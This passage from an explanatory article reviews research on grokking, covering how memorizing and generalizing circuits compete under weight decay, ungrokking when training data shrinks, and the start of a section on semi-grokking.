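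This surprised Filan in the AXRP interview, since there can't be many ways to add two numbers modulo 113, and one might expect gradient descent to find the best one. Varma replied that the trigonometric algorithm is a family of algorithms that differ in how many frequencies they use and how strongly. He added that people who want the best possible network often train a hundred with different seeds and keep the top few, which would be pointless if gradient descent always reached the optimum. The 2023 paper leaves open how the starting parameters determine which circuit the network learns.

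If efficiency varies from run to run, so does the critical dataset size. It also seems to depend on the network's initial parameters. Varma and colleagues found that a network starting from random parameters had a test accuracy of about 70% when trained on some 2,000 sums, while one starting from parameters that already generalized had the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. They concluded that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", and it is better to think of it as a range than as a single number.

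Other researchers have compared norms within single runs. In 14 runs that Kataria followed closely, the norm at generalization was typically 0.42 times the norm at memorization. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports squared norms 7.5 to 28.5 times larger at memorization than after grokking, so the norms themselves were 2.7 to 5.3 times larger. These ratios compare two moments in training rather than two circuits at equal logits, so they don't directly measure the gap in efficiency. In the run that Varma and colleagues picked at random, the norm fell between steps 200 and 1,500 while the logits of *both* circuits were rising, possibly because training was removing parameters that neither circuit needed. Some of the norm at memorization is therefore probably left over from the start of training.

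### Networks with both circuits

During grokking a network contains both circuits, and Varma and colleagues needed a way to separate their contributions. They took one from Chughtai, Chan and Nanda. A network assigns 113 logits to each of 12,769 questions, which makes 1,442,897 numbers. Treat these as one long vector. A purely trigonometric circuit can only produce vectors made up of the cosine patterns that it computes for each candidate answer *c*:

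cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 1, 2, …, 56,

since higher values of *k* repeat the same patterns. The part of the vector that these 56 patterns can reproduce, its projection onto the trigonometric subspace, counts as the output of the generalizing circuit. Whatever remains counts as memorizing.

The patterns depend only on how far the candidate lies from the right answer, so projecting onto them amounts to averaging over all questions. The trigonometric logit of the right answer is the network's average right-answer logit over the whole table, minus the average of all its logits. In effect, the method attributes whatever the network does equally on every question to the generalizing circuit, and whatever varies between questions to the memorizing circuit.

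Varma and colleagues list several flaws in this measure. They can define the memorizing circuit's share only as whatever the projection leaves over, which includes every other irregularity. Both circuits give the right answer a high logit on training sums, so their logits are correlated, and the projection counts some of the memorizing as generalizing. For example, a pure lookup table might give a logit of 10 to the right answer on the 30% of sums it has stored, and to a random wrong answer on the rest. Its right-answer logit would average 3, so the projection would attribute a logit of about 3 to generalizing and only 7 to memorizing, even though the network has no generalizing circuit. In networks close to the critical size, Varma and colleagues even found large negative memorizing logits for the right answers to training sums, probably for this reason. The measure also ignores the wrong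 answers, although the loss depends on how far the right answer's logit exceeds theirs.

By the same arithmetic, a lookup table that has stored a given share of all sums has about that share of its logit norm in the trigonometric subspace. The 95% criterion therefore rules out pure memorizers unless the training set covers nearly all sums, in which case a lookup table and the rule give nearly the same output.

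For the mixed networks, Varma and colleagues used seven dataset sizes between 390 and 1,494 sums. Training from random parameters takes too long at these sizes, so they started from networks that had learned the full table. They confirmed that this led to a lower training loss than a random start. Among networks of similar norm, the ratio of the generalizing logit to the memorizing logit rose steadily across six orders of magnitude as dataset size increased.

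Theorem D.4 implies an effect in this direction if memorizing starts to require a larger norm, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. With the simulation's κ of 1.2, the ratio of the logits is the cube of the ratio of the norms, so a millionfold change would require the norm for memorizing to grow a hundredfold while the dataset grows less than fourfold. Either the right κ is much closer to 2, which makes the division of logits far more sensitive to the norms, or the ratio becomes very large because the memorizing residual in its denominator comes close to zero.

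### Why a rule should need little norm

Weight decay penalizes large parameters whether or not the answers are correct, so it doesn't explain why the general rule can be implemented with small ones. For some simple networks, there are proofs. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) analyzes a network with one hidden layer and squared activations, trained on every sum modulo *p*. It identifies the parameters that give the right answer the largest lead over the wrong ones at a fixed norm. This is close to finding the most efficient circuit, although the norm is somewhat different from the one weight decay uses. If the hidden layer is wide enough, every neuron in the best solution uses a single frequency, as in the trigonometric circuit. Other solutions also fit every sum, but with a smaller lead. In this kind of network, even a small task reaches its critical training-set size, at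 the latest when the training set covers the full table.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, study the same type of network. They prove that if the right answers lead by a wide margin relative to the network's largest parameter, the network must generalize once it has trained on p^(5/3) sums, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Beyond that number, no network can memorize with both a wide margin and small parameters. Since the table has p² sums, the required share of it shrinks as *p* grows. Mohamadi and colleagues measure size by the largest parameter because other work suggests that AdamW limits that quantity. If so, the sum of squares only approximates the measure of size that matters in these experiments.

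A more general explanation is that a rule is shorter than a list. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can print a million ones, but a million random digits have no description much shorter than themselves. An answer between 0 and 112 takes 6.8 bits to store, so 3,800 random answers take about 26,000 bits, and the total grows with each further answer, while the program for addition modulo 113 stays the same length. Varma said in the AXRP interview that the link between small weights and short descriptions is old, and pointed to a 1993 paper by Geoffrey Hinton that derives the squared penalty from the number of bits needed to communicate a network's weights.

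DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tried to observe this in transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, but the size of a compressed file is an upper bound on it. They simplified each network's weights as far as they could without changing its loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result. The compressed file grew while the network memorized and shrank as it generalized, but stayed large in networks trained without regularization. Part of the decrease may be due to a penalty they added during training on the same kind of complexity that the compression exploits. DeMoss and colleagues also object to using weight norm as a measure of simplicity, because a network with small weights can still store detail in the finer digits of those weights.

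A theorem from 2026 meets that objection by ruling out fine digits. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks whose weights are all whole multiples of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest sum of squared weights that computes it satisfies

min ‖θ‖² / δ² ~ K / log₂ K,

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows.

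The proof shows how to convert a network into a program and a program into a network. Every nonzero weight adds at least δ² to the squared norm, so a network with a small norm has few nonzero weights. A program can list these weights, and most of its length is used to record their positions, which takes about log₂ N bits for each of N weights. A small norm therefore implies a short program. Conversely, Musat stores a program in a network by choosing which entries of a matrix are zero, and adds a small circuit that reads the matrix and runs the program. Each nonzero entry then carries almost as many bits as are needed to record its position, so the two bounds nearly match.

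For the sums, the formula gives the shape that Varma and colleagues measured. Going from 2,000 random answers to 4,000 would multiply the smallest squared norm by about 1.9, while the smallest squared norm for the rule would stay the same. Musat also derives an upper limit on the error rate on new data for a network that fits all its training data. The limit is about the length of the network's description divided by the number of examples. It falls toward zero for a fixed rule as data accumulates, but never becomes useful for a memorizing network because the description grows along with the data.

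The theorem supports the direction of the argument, but it can't be used to locate the crossing. It holds only in the limit of very complex functions. Addition modulo 113 is simple, so the fixed overhead that vanishes in the limit may determine which circuit needs the smaller norm. The theorem also requires a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly with a growing memory and can run any program, unlike the one-layer transformers in the grokking experiments. It describes the smallest possible norm, not the norm that training finds. It also concerns the norm needed to get the answer right at all, whereas circuit efficiency concerns the norm needed for a logit of a given size. For ordinary networks without loops, Musat refers to a 2025 result by Jacot that bounds the smallest norm above and below in terms of the size of the smallest logic circuit approximating the same function.

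## Finding both circuits inside one network

Varma and colleagues measured the efficiency of memorizing and of generalizing in separate networks, each with only one kind of circuit. Song and Ye also timed the two processes separately and left interference between them to future work. The explanation of grokking, however, needs both mechanisms in the same network at the same time. The projection onto trigonometric patterns can't show whether both are present, because it counts everything left over as memorizing. In 2023, two groups looked for the mechanisms neuron by neuron.

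### A handful of neurons takes over

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) used a task called sparse parity. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers in three fixed positions, which the network has to learn. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, and its training set contained 1,000 of the roughly one trillion possible inputs. The researchers trained it five times with weight decay, each time with a different random seed, and it grokked.

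Their loss function differs from cross-entropy in a way that matters here. For an output f(x) and a right answer y of 1 or −1, the hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y·f(x)),

which is exactly zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The data then stop pushing the outputs up, and weight decay is the main force left.

Merrill and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed them one at a time, smallest first. The active subnetwork is the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that still gives the same answers as the full network. This set was large while the network was failing on new data, and it shrank by orders of magnitude just as the test loss fell. At the end of the five runs, it contained 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

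Merrill and colleagues then traced those few neurons back through training. Until slightly before the transition, their average norm was about the same as that of the other neurons and of a random control group of equal size. Then it grew rapidly. The neurons that had dominated during memorization grew slightly before the transition and died out afterward, and weight decay drove most of the network's neurons toward zero. They also checked how often the few neurons alone agreed with the full network on 100 test inputs. At the transition, these neurons came to account for the full network's predictions, while the remaining neurons agreed with it less often.

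Merrill and colleagues selected the final subnetwork by the size of its weights, so its norm had to be large at the end. But the method did not guarantee that six or eight neurons would be enough, that they would look ordinary during memorization, or that their growth would coincide with generalization. Merrill and colleagues think this growth probably caused the change in predictions, although they did not intervene on it.

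The sizes suggest what the subnetwork computes. Three numbers that are each 1 or −1 have eight combinations, and a network can compute their product with one neuron for each combination. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons. A four-neuron solution exists, but training never found it. A circuit with fewer neurons doesn't necessarily have a smaller norm, so training may still have found the most efficient circuit.

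They also doubt that the early, dense network is purely memorizing. In a separate experiment with transformers, test accuracy on modular addition was above chance before grokking. It matched the share of test sums that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the swapped sum in its training data. On division, where swapping changes the answer, accuracy before grokking was near zero.

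Sparse parity therefore shows one mechanism replacing another, but it can't show how well the two coexist. Once the network has learned the rule, memorized examples are no longer useful, because the rule gives the right answer on all of them.

### Wrong labels as a test

Even a network that has learned the rule must memorize wrong labels to fit them. Suppose the training set labels 60 + 70 modulo 113 as 45 instead of 17. The generalizing circuit outputs 17, and no other general rule will produce this error along with thousands of other random ones, so the network can fit the label only by storing it. Accuracy on the wrong labels therefore measures memorization, while accuracy on correct test sums measures generalization.

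Each wrong label also has its own price. Fitting one more of them lowers the loss on a single example, which reduces the average over *D* examples by some amount ℓ/*D*. If it also raises the squared parameter norm by Δ, then storing the label pays only when

ℓ/*D* > ½αΔ.

The strength of weight decay, α, matters in this comparison. It canceled out in the simulation because both circuits fit the training data equally well. Here only memorization can fit the wrong labels, so α determines how much norm is worth using to fit them. With strong enough weight decay, the network should stop fitting the wrong labels and keep the rule, which fits all the clean examples with a fixed norm.

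Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, ran this test on addition modulo 97. They trained on half of the 9,409 sums and gave random answers to 35% of those, about 1,650 sums. Their main network had 500 hidden neurons that square their input, and it learned by minimizing squared error. The outcome depended on weight decay:

| Weight decay | Wrong labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
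| 0 | The network memorizes nearly all of them | Near 100% |
| 5 | It memorizes some and gives the true answer for the rest | Near 100% |
| 15 | It gives the true answer for nearly all of them | Near 100% |
| 20 | It first gives the true answers, then fails on all data | Reaches 100%, then falls to chance |

At a weight decay of 15, the network scores about 65% on its own training set because it predicts the correct answers for the other 35%, whose labels are wrong. With regularization, such networks first reach high accuracy on both training and test data, then abruptly stop fitting the wrong labels. The collapse at a weight decay of 20 is a separate effect, in which the weights shrink toward zero after the network has generalized. Doshi and colleagues saw this only with certain activation functions and with optimizers like Adam.

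The top row does not fit easily with the original circuit-efficiency explanation, because the network generalized without weight decay. The other rows are what we would expect if each exception requires some weight norm.

### Sorting the neurons

Doshi and colleagues could also say which neurons were doing what. In the trigonometric method, the weights that connect a neuron to the numbers 0 to 96 trace out a wave with a single frequency. A Fourier transform splits any list of weights into such waves, with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on. The inverse participation ratio,

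IPR = Σ s⁴ / (Σ s²)²,

is 1 if a single component has all the strength and 1/97 if the strength is spread evenly. They averaged this ratio over the three sets of weights attached to each neuron.

Without weight decay, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low. When Doshi and colleagues pruned neurons starting from the lowest ratio, accuracy on the wrong labels dropped while accuracy on test sums and clean training sums stayed high. When they started from the highest ratio, test accuracy dropped but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between periodic weights and good generalization, because each pruning order damaged one ability and largely spared the other.

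The two groups also compete for the output. On a sum with a wrong label, the logits had two peaks, one at the true answer and one at the wrong label. The wrong peak was higher without weight decay, the two were similar at a weight decay of 5, and the wrong one was much lower at 15. At 5, removing the periodic neurons raised accuracy on the wrong labels, so the network had still been storing answers that the rule overrode. Similarly, the two lookup tables in the simulation by Varma and colleagues add their logits, and the larger one determines the output.

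Weight decay works mainly by turning low-ratio neurons into periodic ones. Batch normalization, a layer that rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor, instead kept the low-ratio neurons but gave them small factors. This is closer to what happens in the simulation.

The split between memorizing and generalizing neurons wasn't complete, however. A squaring neuron produces the cosine that the trigonometric method needs along with several unwanted ones, and the unwanted ones cancel only approximately across 500 neurons. With little or no weight decay, the low-ratio neurons helped to cancel the remainder while also memorizing wrong labels. The cancellation barely affected accuracy, which depends only on which logit is largest, but Doshi and colleagues could see it in the test loss.

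### When the boundary runs through the neurons

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, repeated the experiment with much heavier noise. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on half of the sums modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. At 80%, the training set had about 1,280 correct examples and 5,100 wrong ones. The network then answered new sums poorly, which could suggest that it had only memorized.

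Liu and Lu then kept the strongest frequency in each neuron and deleted the rest. The filtered network reached nearly perfect test accuracy, while the deleted parts, run as a separate network, mostly reproduced the wrong labels. The full network had therefore learned the rule, but memorization was overriding it in the output. Low test accuracy alone is poor evidence that a network lacks a generalizing circuit.

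The filter keeps only what a trigonometric circuit would use, but it does not build in the whole rule, because it does not set the phases of the waves. For the method to work, the phases of a neuron's two input waves must add up to the phase of its output wave. In the trained networks they approximately did, and that alignment must have come from training.

Removing whole neurons worked much less well. In wide networks, Liu and Lu could find two non-overlapping sets of neurons, one for generalizing and one for storing wrong labels. But the generalizing set was far less accurate than the filtered full network, even after they filtered that set too, so much of the rule was evidently in neurons that the sorting had discarded. The two filtered parts also don't add up to the original network, because the ReLU of a sum generally differs from the sum of the ReLUs.

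In a transformer, the two circuits separated only partially. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its final layer, test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8%. The filtered network still reproduced more than a third of the wrong labels it had memorized.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence against separate mechanisms in *Reason to Rote*. They trained small transformers on ordinary four-digit addition with 5% wrong labels. The networks learned to add first, and at that stage they gave the true answer even for the mislabeled sums. They memorized the wrong labels later, by adjusting what they had already learned. In one example, the training set gave 6108 for 3536 + 4028, which is 7564. A neuron that normally responds to sums between 7,000 and 9,000 dropped from an activation of 2.07 to 0.18 on this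 one input and kept its general pattern elsewhere. For about half of the mislabeled sums, the first digit of the true answer was still readable halfway through the trained network's layers, and the last layers replaced it with the wrong digit.

Du and colleagues also traced the components behind memorization and generalization on a second task, which required combining two facts. The components used for generalizing appeared to be a subset of those used for memorizing. Erasing the intermediate fact from the network's internal state impaired generalization most, but it also substantially impaired recall of the wrong labels, which a plain lookup table could do without that fact.

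As Du and colleagues point out, these networks learned in the opposite order from a grokking network, which memorizes first. A grokking network can't build its memorization on a rule it hasn't learned yet. Their result applies better to a network that already generalizes and then starts to memorize.

In larger networks, the separation is also only partial. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. They then kept only the directions in a layer's weights to which the outputs were most sensitive. When they kept about 45 directions in the first layer, the classifier was almost as accurate as before on photographs but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, no choice of directions separated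 performance on photographs from memorization of the noise images. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes memorization in language models as hard to pinpoint and probably widely distributed, although some of the directions involved are concentrated in particular layers.

Forcing memorization and generalization into separate neurons hurts performance. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a language model in which repeated text could change only designated memorization neurons, while all other text could change only the remaining neurons. Even with all its neurons in place, the model performed worse than a normally trained one, and removing the memorization neurons did more harm as training went on. Some sharing between the two functions apparently helps the model.

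### Two circuits or a continuum?

These experiments support the existence of two distinguishable mechanisms, one that memorizes and one that generalizes, but they don't show that the two use separate parts of the network. In small networks trained on parity or modular addition, researchers can damage one mechanism and mostly spare the other. How well this works depends on the activation function, the amount of noise and whether researchers divide the network by whole neurons or within individual neurons.

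If the circuits share parameters in this way, their squared norms no longer simply add up, and the norm needed for memorizing depends on what else the network contains. Storing an exception by adjusting an existing neuron might need less norm than storing the same answer in a network with no rule, or it might need more, because the stored answer has to outweigh the rule's logit. These experiments didn't measure which is the case. The critical dataset size estimated by comparing single-circuit networks could therefore be wrong for a mixed one. The basic efficiency argument should still hold, since each additional arbitrary answer should require more norm and an additional example of the rule should require none.

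A more serious problem would be a range of solutions between memorizing and generalizing. The network that memorizes sums but treats 60 + 70 and 70 + 60 alike is a modest example. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a more extreme one, a linear network that can't memorize its noisy training sample. It first settles on a solution that captures only part of the pattern in the data, with a large gap between training and test error. Later it abruptly learns the rest and the gap closes, so the early solution is an incomplete version of the final one rather than a competing solution.

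Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation "relies on there being no circuits in between the two clusters". That assumption looks reasonable for modular addition, where the known intermediate solution adds only the swapped versions of the training sums. On a task with many intermediate solutions, weight decay would still favor the most efficient one that fits the data, but each would overtake the previous one at a different dataset size. There would then be several critical dataset sizes instead of one, and test accuracy could rise in steps or gradually instead of sharply. A network with middling test accuracy might then contain one partly generalizing circuit instead of two similarly efficient ones.

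## Ungrokking: shrinking the dataset after generalization

If memorizing is cheaper than following the rule on a small dataset, then a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorizing when someone takes away enough of its training examples. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal before they looked for it, and named it ungrokking. (Some later work uses the word for networks that never generalized in the first place.)

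When the dataset first shrinks, training accuracy stays at 100% and the average cross-entropy loss stays about the same, because the rule still answers every remaining sum correctly. But memorizing becomes more efficient, because the network has far fewer answers to store. If the dataset is now below the critical size, gradient descent should gradually strengthen the stored answers and weaken the rule, until the network gets most sums outside the dataset wrong.

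Two further predictions make the claim easier to refute. If one trains a grokked network on subsets of many sizes until each run settles, test accuracy should drop sharply, from very high to near chance, as subset size falls past the critical size. The final accuracy should also be the same for weak and strong weight decay, as Theorem D.4 suggests.

### Training on ever smaller subsets

In 2023, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset of them. Their most detailed sweep, in which they also compared the two circuits' logits, used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 sums (3% to 12% of the total), each about 25% larger than the last, with ten random seeds per size. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to a poor level, and on an intermediate size it settled at a middling value. Training accuracy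 stayed at 100% throughout.

The network had already trained on the full table, including the test sums, so its perfect score at the start does not prove that it was using the rule. A network that had memorized all 12,769 answers would score just as well. But weight decay should erode memorized answers that are no longer in the training set, whatever the size of that set. In a second sweep, test accuracy stayed high with the larger training subsets and dropped to nearly zero only with the smaller ones, which is hard to explain if the network had been relying on memorized answers.

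The second sweep also varied the strength of weight decay, and the curves of final accuracy against subset size overlapped almost perfectly. This suggests that the ratio of the parameter norms the two circuits need to produce the same logits is about the same for high and low logits, as the prediction requires, at least over the range of weight decay tested.

Weight decay strongly affects whether randomly initialized networks grok. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes networks with about 12,000 parameters trained on 80% of the addition table modulo 10. The share that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. These results are consistent with the overlapping ungrokking curves. A randomly initialized network has to find the generalizing circuit before training ends, and stronger decay can help it do so, whereas an ungrokking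 experiment tests whether a network keeps the generalizing circuit it already has. The result at 1.0 does show that the independence from weight decay must have a limit, because a strong enough penalty stops a network from learning either circuit.

Weight decay should still affect how long ungrokking takes, since it drives the switch to memorization. In the AXRP interview, Varma said he was fairly sure he remembered ungrokking being slower with weaker decay, though the paper doesn't include that result.

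Varma and colleagues repeated the test on nine other tasks involving modular arithmetic or the composition of permutations. Each network first learned the full table and then trained on a subset for 100,000 steps. Test accuracy fell below 100% in many cases, often to nearly zero. On most tasks, the fall came at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. They don't explain the exceptions. Ungrokking may be slower with weak decay, in which case those runs may not have finished within 100,000 steps. If so, longer runs would remove the exceptions. Otherwise, the exceptions would be evidence that the relative efficiency of the memorizing and generalizing solutions does depend on the size of the logits on some tasks.

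The theory alone does not predict where the fall should occur. Varma at first told Filan that they could predict the exact dataset size, then agreed that they could predict only that there would be a sharp change and that weight decay would not move it. Measurements of efficiency can provide an estimate, however. In written answers to the company Arize AI, Rohin Shah explained how Varma and colleagues had estimated the critical size from their single-circuit networks. The generalizing networks usually had a parameter norm between 27 and 33, and the memorizing ones reached that norm at 500 to 1,000 examples. Ungrokking to middling accuracy happens at about the same dataset sizes. The estimate is rough, because the comparison as Shah described it does not hold the logits equal, and a range spanning a factor of two is not hard to hit. Still, networks trained on random answers gave approximately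 the right size for an experiment that used only true sums, which supports the theory better than the existence of a threshold alone.

### Forgetting with nothing new to learn

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on something new, which researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. Several reviewers asked how ungrokking differed from this, and Varma and colleagues added a passage to their paper in reply. They accept that ungrokking is a special case of catastrophic forgetting, but say they can make much more precise predictions about it.

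In the usual case of catastrophic forgetting, a network learns task A and then trains on task B. Training on B changes parameters that A also relies on, so performance on A drops. In ungrokking, the experimenter only removes examples. The remaining sums all follow the rule, and the network answers them correctly throughout, so conflicting data can't explain why the network stops using the rule.

A network can still answer the missing sums after most of the table is removed from its training data, and it fails only when the remaining subset becomes small enough. Simple disuse would not explain this threshold. If weight decay just eroded any ability that training no longer exercised, accuracy on the missing sums should fall steadily as more sums are removed. But every remaining example still exercises the rule.

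Ungrokking is also hard to reconcile with some other explanations of grokking. On one view, generalization is delayed because the network takes time to find good internal representations of the numbers. Varma pointed out in the AXRP interview that a grokked network already has those representations, so this view needs another factor to explain why the network would lose them. On another view, training moves at random among parameter settings that fit the data until it finds one that generalizes. If the network then stays there, ungrokking should not happen. If it can leave, a grokked network should eventually stop generalizing even when trained on its original dataset. Varma and colleagues reported in an online discussion that this did not happen in their experiments, although they often trained for much longer than the network took to grok.

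These arguments are strongest against single-cause theories. A network might need both good representations and an efficient circuit, and the ungrokking experiments show only that good representations are not enough. The experiments also don't rule out that representations determine how long the original delay lasts, a question the circuit-efficiency explanation leaves open.

Filan asked whether the theory could explain elastic weight consolidation, a known remedy for catastrophic forgetting that slows changes to the parameters most important for the old task. Varma thought an explanation did not follow directly from the theory, because the remedy suggests that different abilities depend on different weights, and the theory does not specify where in the network the circuits are. In ungrokking, the method would presumably delay the return to memorizing without changing which circuit is more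 efficient.

### A sharp fall from a gradual change

It is tempting to conclude from a sudden fall in accuracy that the network has suddenly exchanged one mechanism for the other. The two-circuit simulation shows why this doesn't follow. With its setting of κ = 1.2, the ratio of the generalizing weight to the memorizing weight is the cube of P_mem/P_gen. Suppose that adding a few examples raises P_mem from 5% below P_gen to 5% above it, and that the two weights always add up to 9:

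| P_mem/P_gen | Generalizing weight | Memorizing weight | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.15 | 4.85 | 1.56 | 0% |
| 1.05 | 4.83 | 4.17 | 0.88 | 100% |

The generalizing circuit's share of the logits rises only from 46% to 54%. Test loss falls by less than half. But every test answer changes from wrong to right, because the generalizing weight has overtaken the memorizing one. (If κ were 2 or more, the best solution would contain only one circuit, and the internal change would be abrupt too.)

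In real networks the accuracy curve is less extreme, because the generalizing circuit's lead over the memorizing one varies from sum to sum. Suppose the lead is normally distributed across the test sums, with a standard deviation of 2 logits. An average lead of −4 then gives an accuracy of about 2%, a lead of 0 gives 50%, a lead of 1 gives 69%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. The width of the transition therefore depends on how much the lead varies between sums and how fast its average changes.

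This helps to reconcile two descriptions in the paper by Varma and colleagues. They call the fall in accuracy a sharp transition in the sweep over weight decay, but a smooth function of dataset size when they return to the seven-size sweep. The transition covers a small part of the range from a few hundred sums to the full table, but accuracy takes intermediate values within it. They suggest that as the dataset grows, the generalizing circuit becomes stronger than the memorizing circuit on a smoothly increasing number of inputs, which fits the steady rise in the ratio of the two circuits' logits.

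The experiments therefore support a steep change in behavior near a particular dataset size, but they don't establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense, with a discontinuity at an exact point. The steepness alone is weak evidence for two separate circuits, because a single mechanism that changed gradually could also produce a steep accuracy curve. The independence from weight decay is a more specific prediction and is less likely to follow from another theory by chance.

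### Why the starting point matters

Varma and colleagues call a single critical size an oversimplification because grokked networks reached 70% test accuracy with less than half the data that a randomly initialized one needed. They attribute the gap to the starting parameters and the course of training, which affect the circuits that a network finds. The size of the gap is approximate. The figure of about 2,000 sums for a random start comes from a single run. If the seven subset sizes were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as they describe, only one, about 955, lies in the range of 800 to 1,000 that they give for grokked networks.

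The randomly initialized network may have learned a less efficient version of the generalizing circuit than it could have, which would need more data to beat memorizing. The networks that started from the full-table solution reached lower training losses, which supports this explanation. If so, the lower threshold is the better estimate of where the two circuits are equally efficient. It also fits the estimate of 500 to 1,000 from the measured norms.

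The opposite error is also possible. A grokked network could stay stuck near the generalizing solution after memorizing had become more efficient, if every small step away raised the loss. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. For example, water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* attributes grokking itself to hysteresis. In its account, a network remains in a poor solution until the noise from training on random batches of examples carries it over a barrier. Varma and colleagues used the entire training set for every update, so their networks had no such noise, and a stuck network might not have escaped.

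The lower training losses count against this second reading but don't exclude it, since a solution can be better than the one from a random start without being the best. A more direct test would be to let a network ungrok and then give the examples back a few at a time. If the network recovered the rule at the same dataset size where it had lost it, its training history would not matter much. If it needed considerably more data, either hysteresis would be at least part of the explanation or the network would have to search for the generalizing circuit again. Varma and colleagues do not report such a test.

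Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, offers a different theory of the threshold for networks with one hidden layer. During one stage of training, each hidden neuron's weights change to increase a function that measures how closely the neuron's activity tracks the right answers. If the neurons square their input and the dataset contains the whole table for addition modulo an odd number *M*, every local maximum of this function is a wave with a single frequency, as in the trigonometric circuit. Tian proves that a random sample of about *M* log *M* sums, up to a constant factor, is enough to preserve these maxima. The required share of the table therefore shrinks roughly as (log *M*)/*M*, and experiments with different values of *M* follow this curve closely.

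Tian shows that in an extreme case where all the training sums have the same answer, only memorizing peaks remain. In between, both kinds can coexist, and which one a neuron reaches depends on how training proceeds, not only on the amount of data. For example, with 20% of the sums modulo 127, networks reached the single-frequency solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but a memorizing one at 0.005.

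Tian presents ungrokking as a natural consequence of the theory, because removing examples reshapes the landscape and the weights move to a memorizing peak. But the landscape is derived for hidden weights that are still close to random, and an ungrokking network starts with trained ones, which leaves a gap in the argument. Tian attributes the threshold to having too few examples left to maintain the generalizing peaks, whereas Varma and colleagues attribute it to memorizing becoming the more efficient way to fit the data. Repeating the ungrokking experiment with several primes could help compare the theories, since Tian's predicts how the threshold grows with *M* and circuit efficiency does not.

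### Few independent tests

Independent replications of the dataset-shrinking experiment seem rare as of late 2026. Most of the evidence for the two precise predictions still comes from the 2023 paper and one type of small transformer, so the agreement across the paper's other tasks matters more.

In the closest later experiment, *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026), a network lost a rule even though nobody removed any data. Li and Sreedhar trained a language model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it matched pronouns to names, for example by continuing "Sue cried because" with *she* rather than *he*. In one run, the model chose correctly on 94% of the items with female names by step 925, but on almost none by step 3,500. It still got the items with male names right. *He* is more common in the text overall, and the model's general preference for it had overridden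 the cue from the name.

Li and Sreedhar also tracked the average difference between the log-probabilities of *she* and *he*. In the two web runs where this measure was reliable, it crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy. Behavior thus changed suddenly when one of two competing tendencies overtook the other, much as in the two-circuit model, but here the stronger tendency was a crude statistical pattern rather than a set of memorized examples. Li and Sreedhar did not compare the norms of the two mechanisms or identify a critical dataset size. The frequency of examples of the rule in the text best predicted whether the rule would survive.

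They also edited a corpus of simple stories, where the rule normally survives, by changing *she* to *he* after girls' names. The rule was destroyed in all three runs when they changed every instance, but in none when they changed 44%, which made evidence for and against the rule about equally common. Losing the rule this way is closer to ordinary catastrophic forgetting than to ungrokking, because the edited text contradicts the rule. Adding supporting examples to the web text did not restore the rule in any run that passed their controls, even at three times the density found in the stories, so the rule's survival does not depend only on how often the text supports it.

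Test accuracy can also collapse late in training for reasons unrelated to dataset size. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognize handwritten digits without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and had dropped to around 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed perfect and the parameter norm kept growing. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports a collapse in both of the models it examines and calls it anti-grokking. This differs from ungrokking, although the accuracy curves can look similar, because the training set never changed and there was no weight decay to favor a more efficient circuit.

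A cleaner extension would apply the original procedure to a network that had grokked without weight decay. Filan proposed this in the AXRP interview, and Varma agreed that the theory predicts a critical subset size in that case too, as long as some other pressure in training favors efficient circuits. He added that dataset size might not be the right thing to vary, depending on the pressure.

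## Semi-grokking: training near the critical dataset size

In an ungrokking experiment, the network already follows the rule when the dataset shrinks. Varma and colleagues also considered training a network from random parameters on a dataset close to the critical size, where memorizing and generalizing are about equally efficient. They thought such a network might generalize late, as in ordinary grokking, but only partly, so that its test accuracy would settle between chance and 100%. They called this semi-grokking and demonstrated it in 2023.

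### One winner or a mixture

Circuit efficiency allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it, because the two cases of Theorem D.4 lead to different outcomes near the critical dataset size. Which case applies depends on κ, the number that sets how fast a circuit's logits grow when all its parameters grow together.

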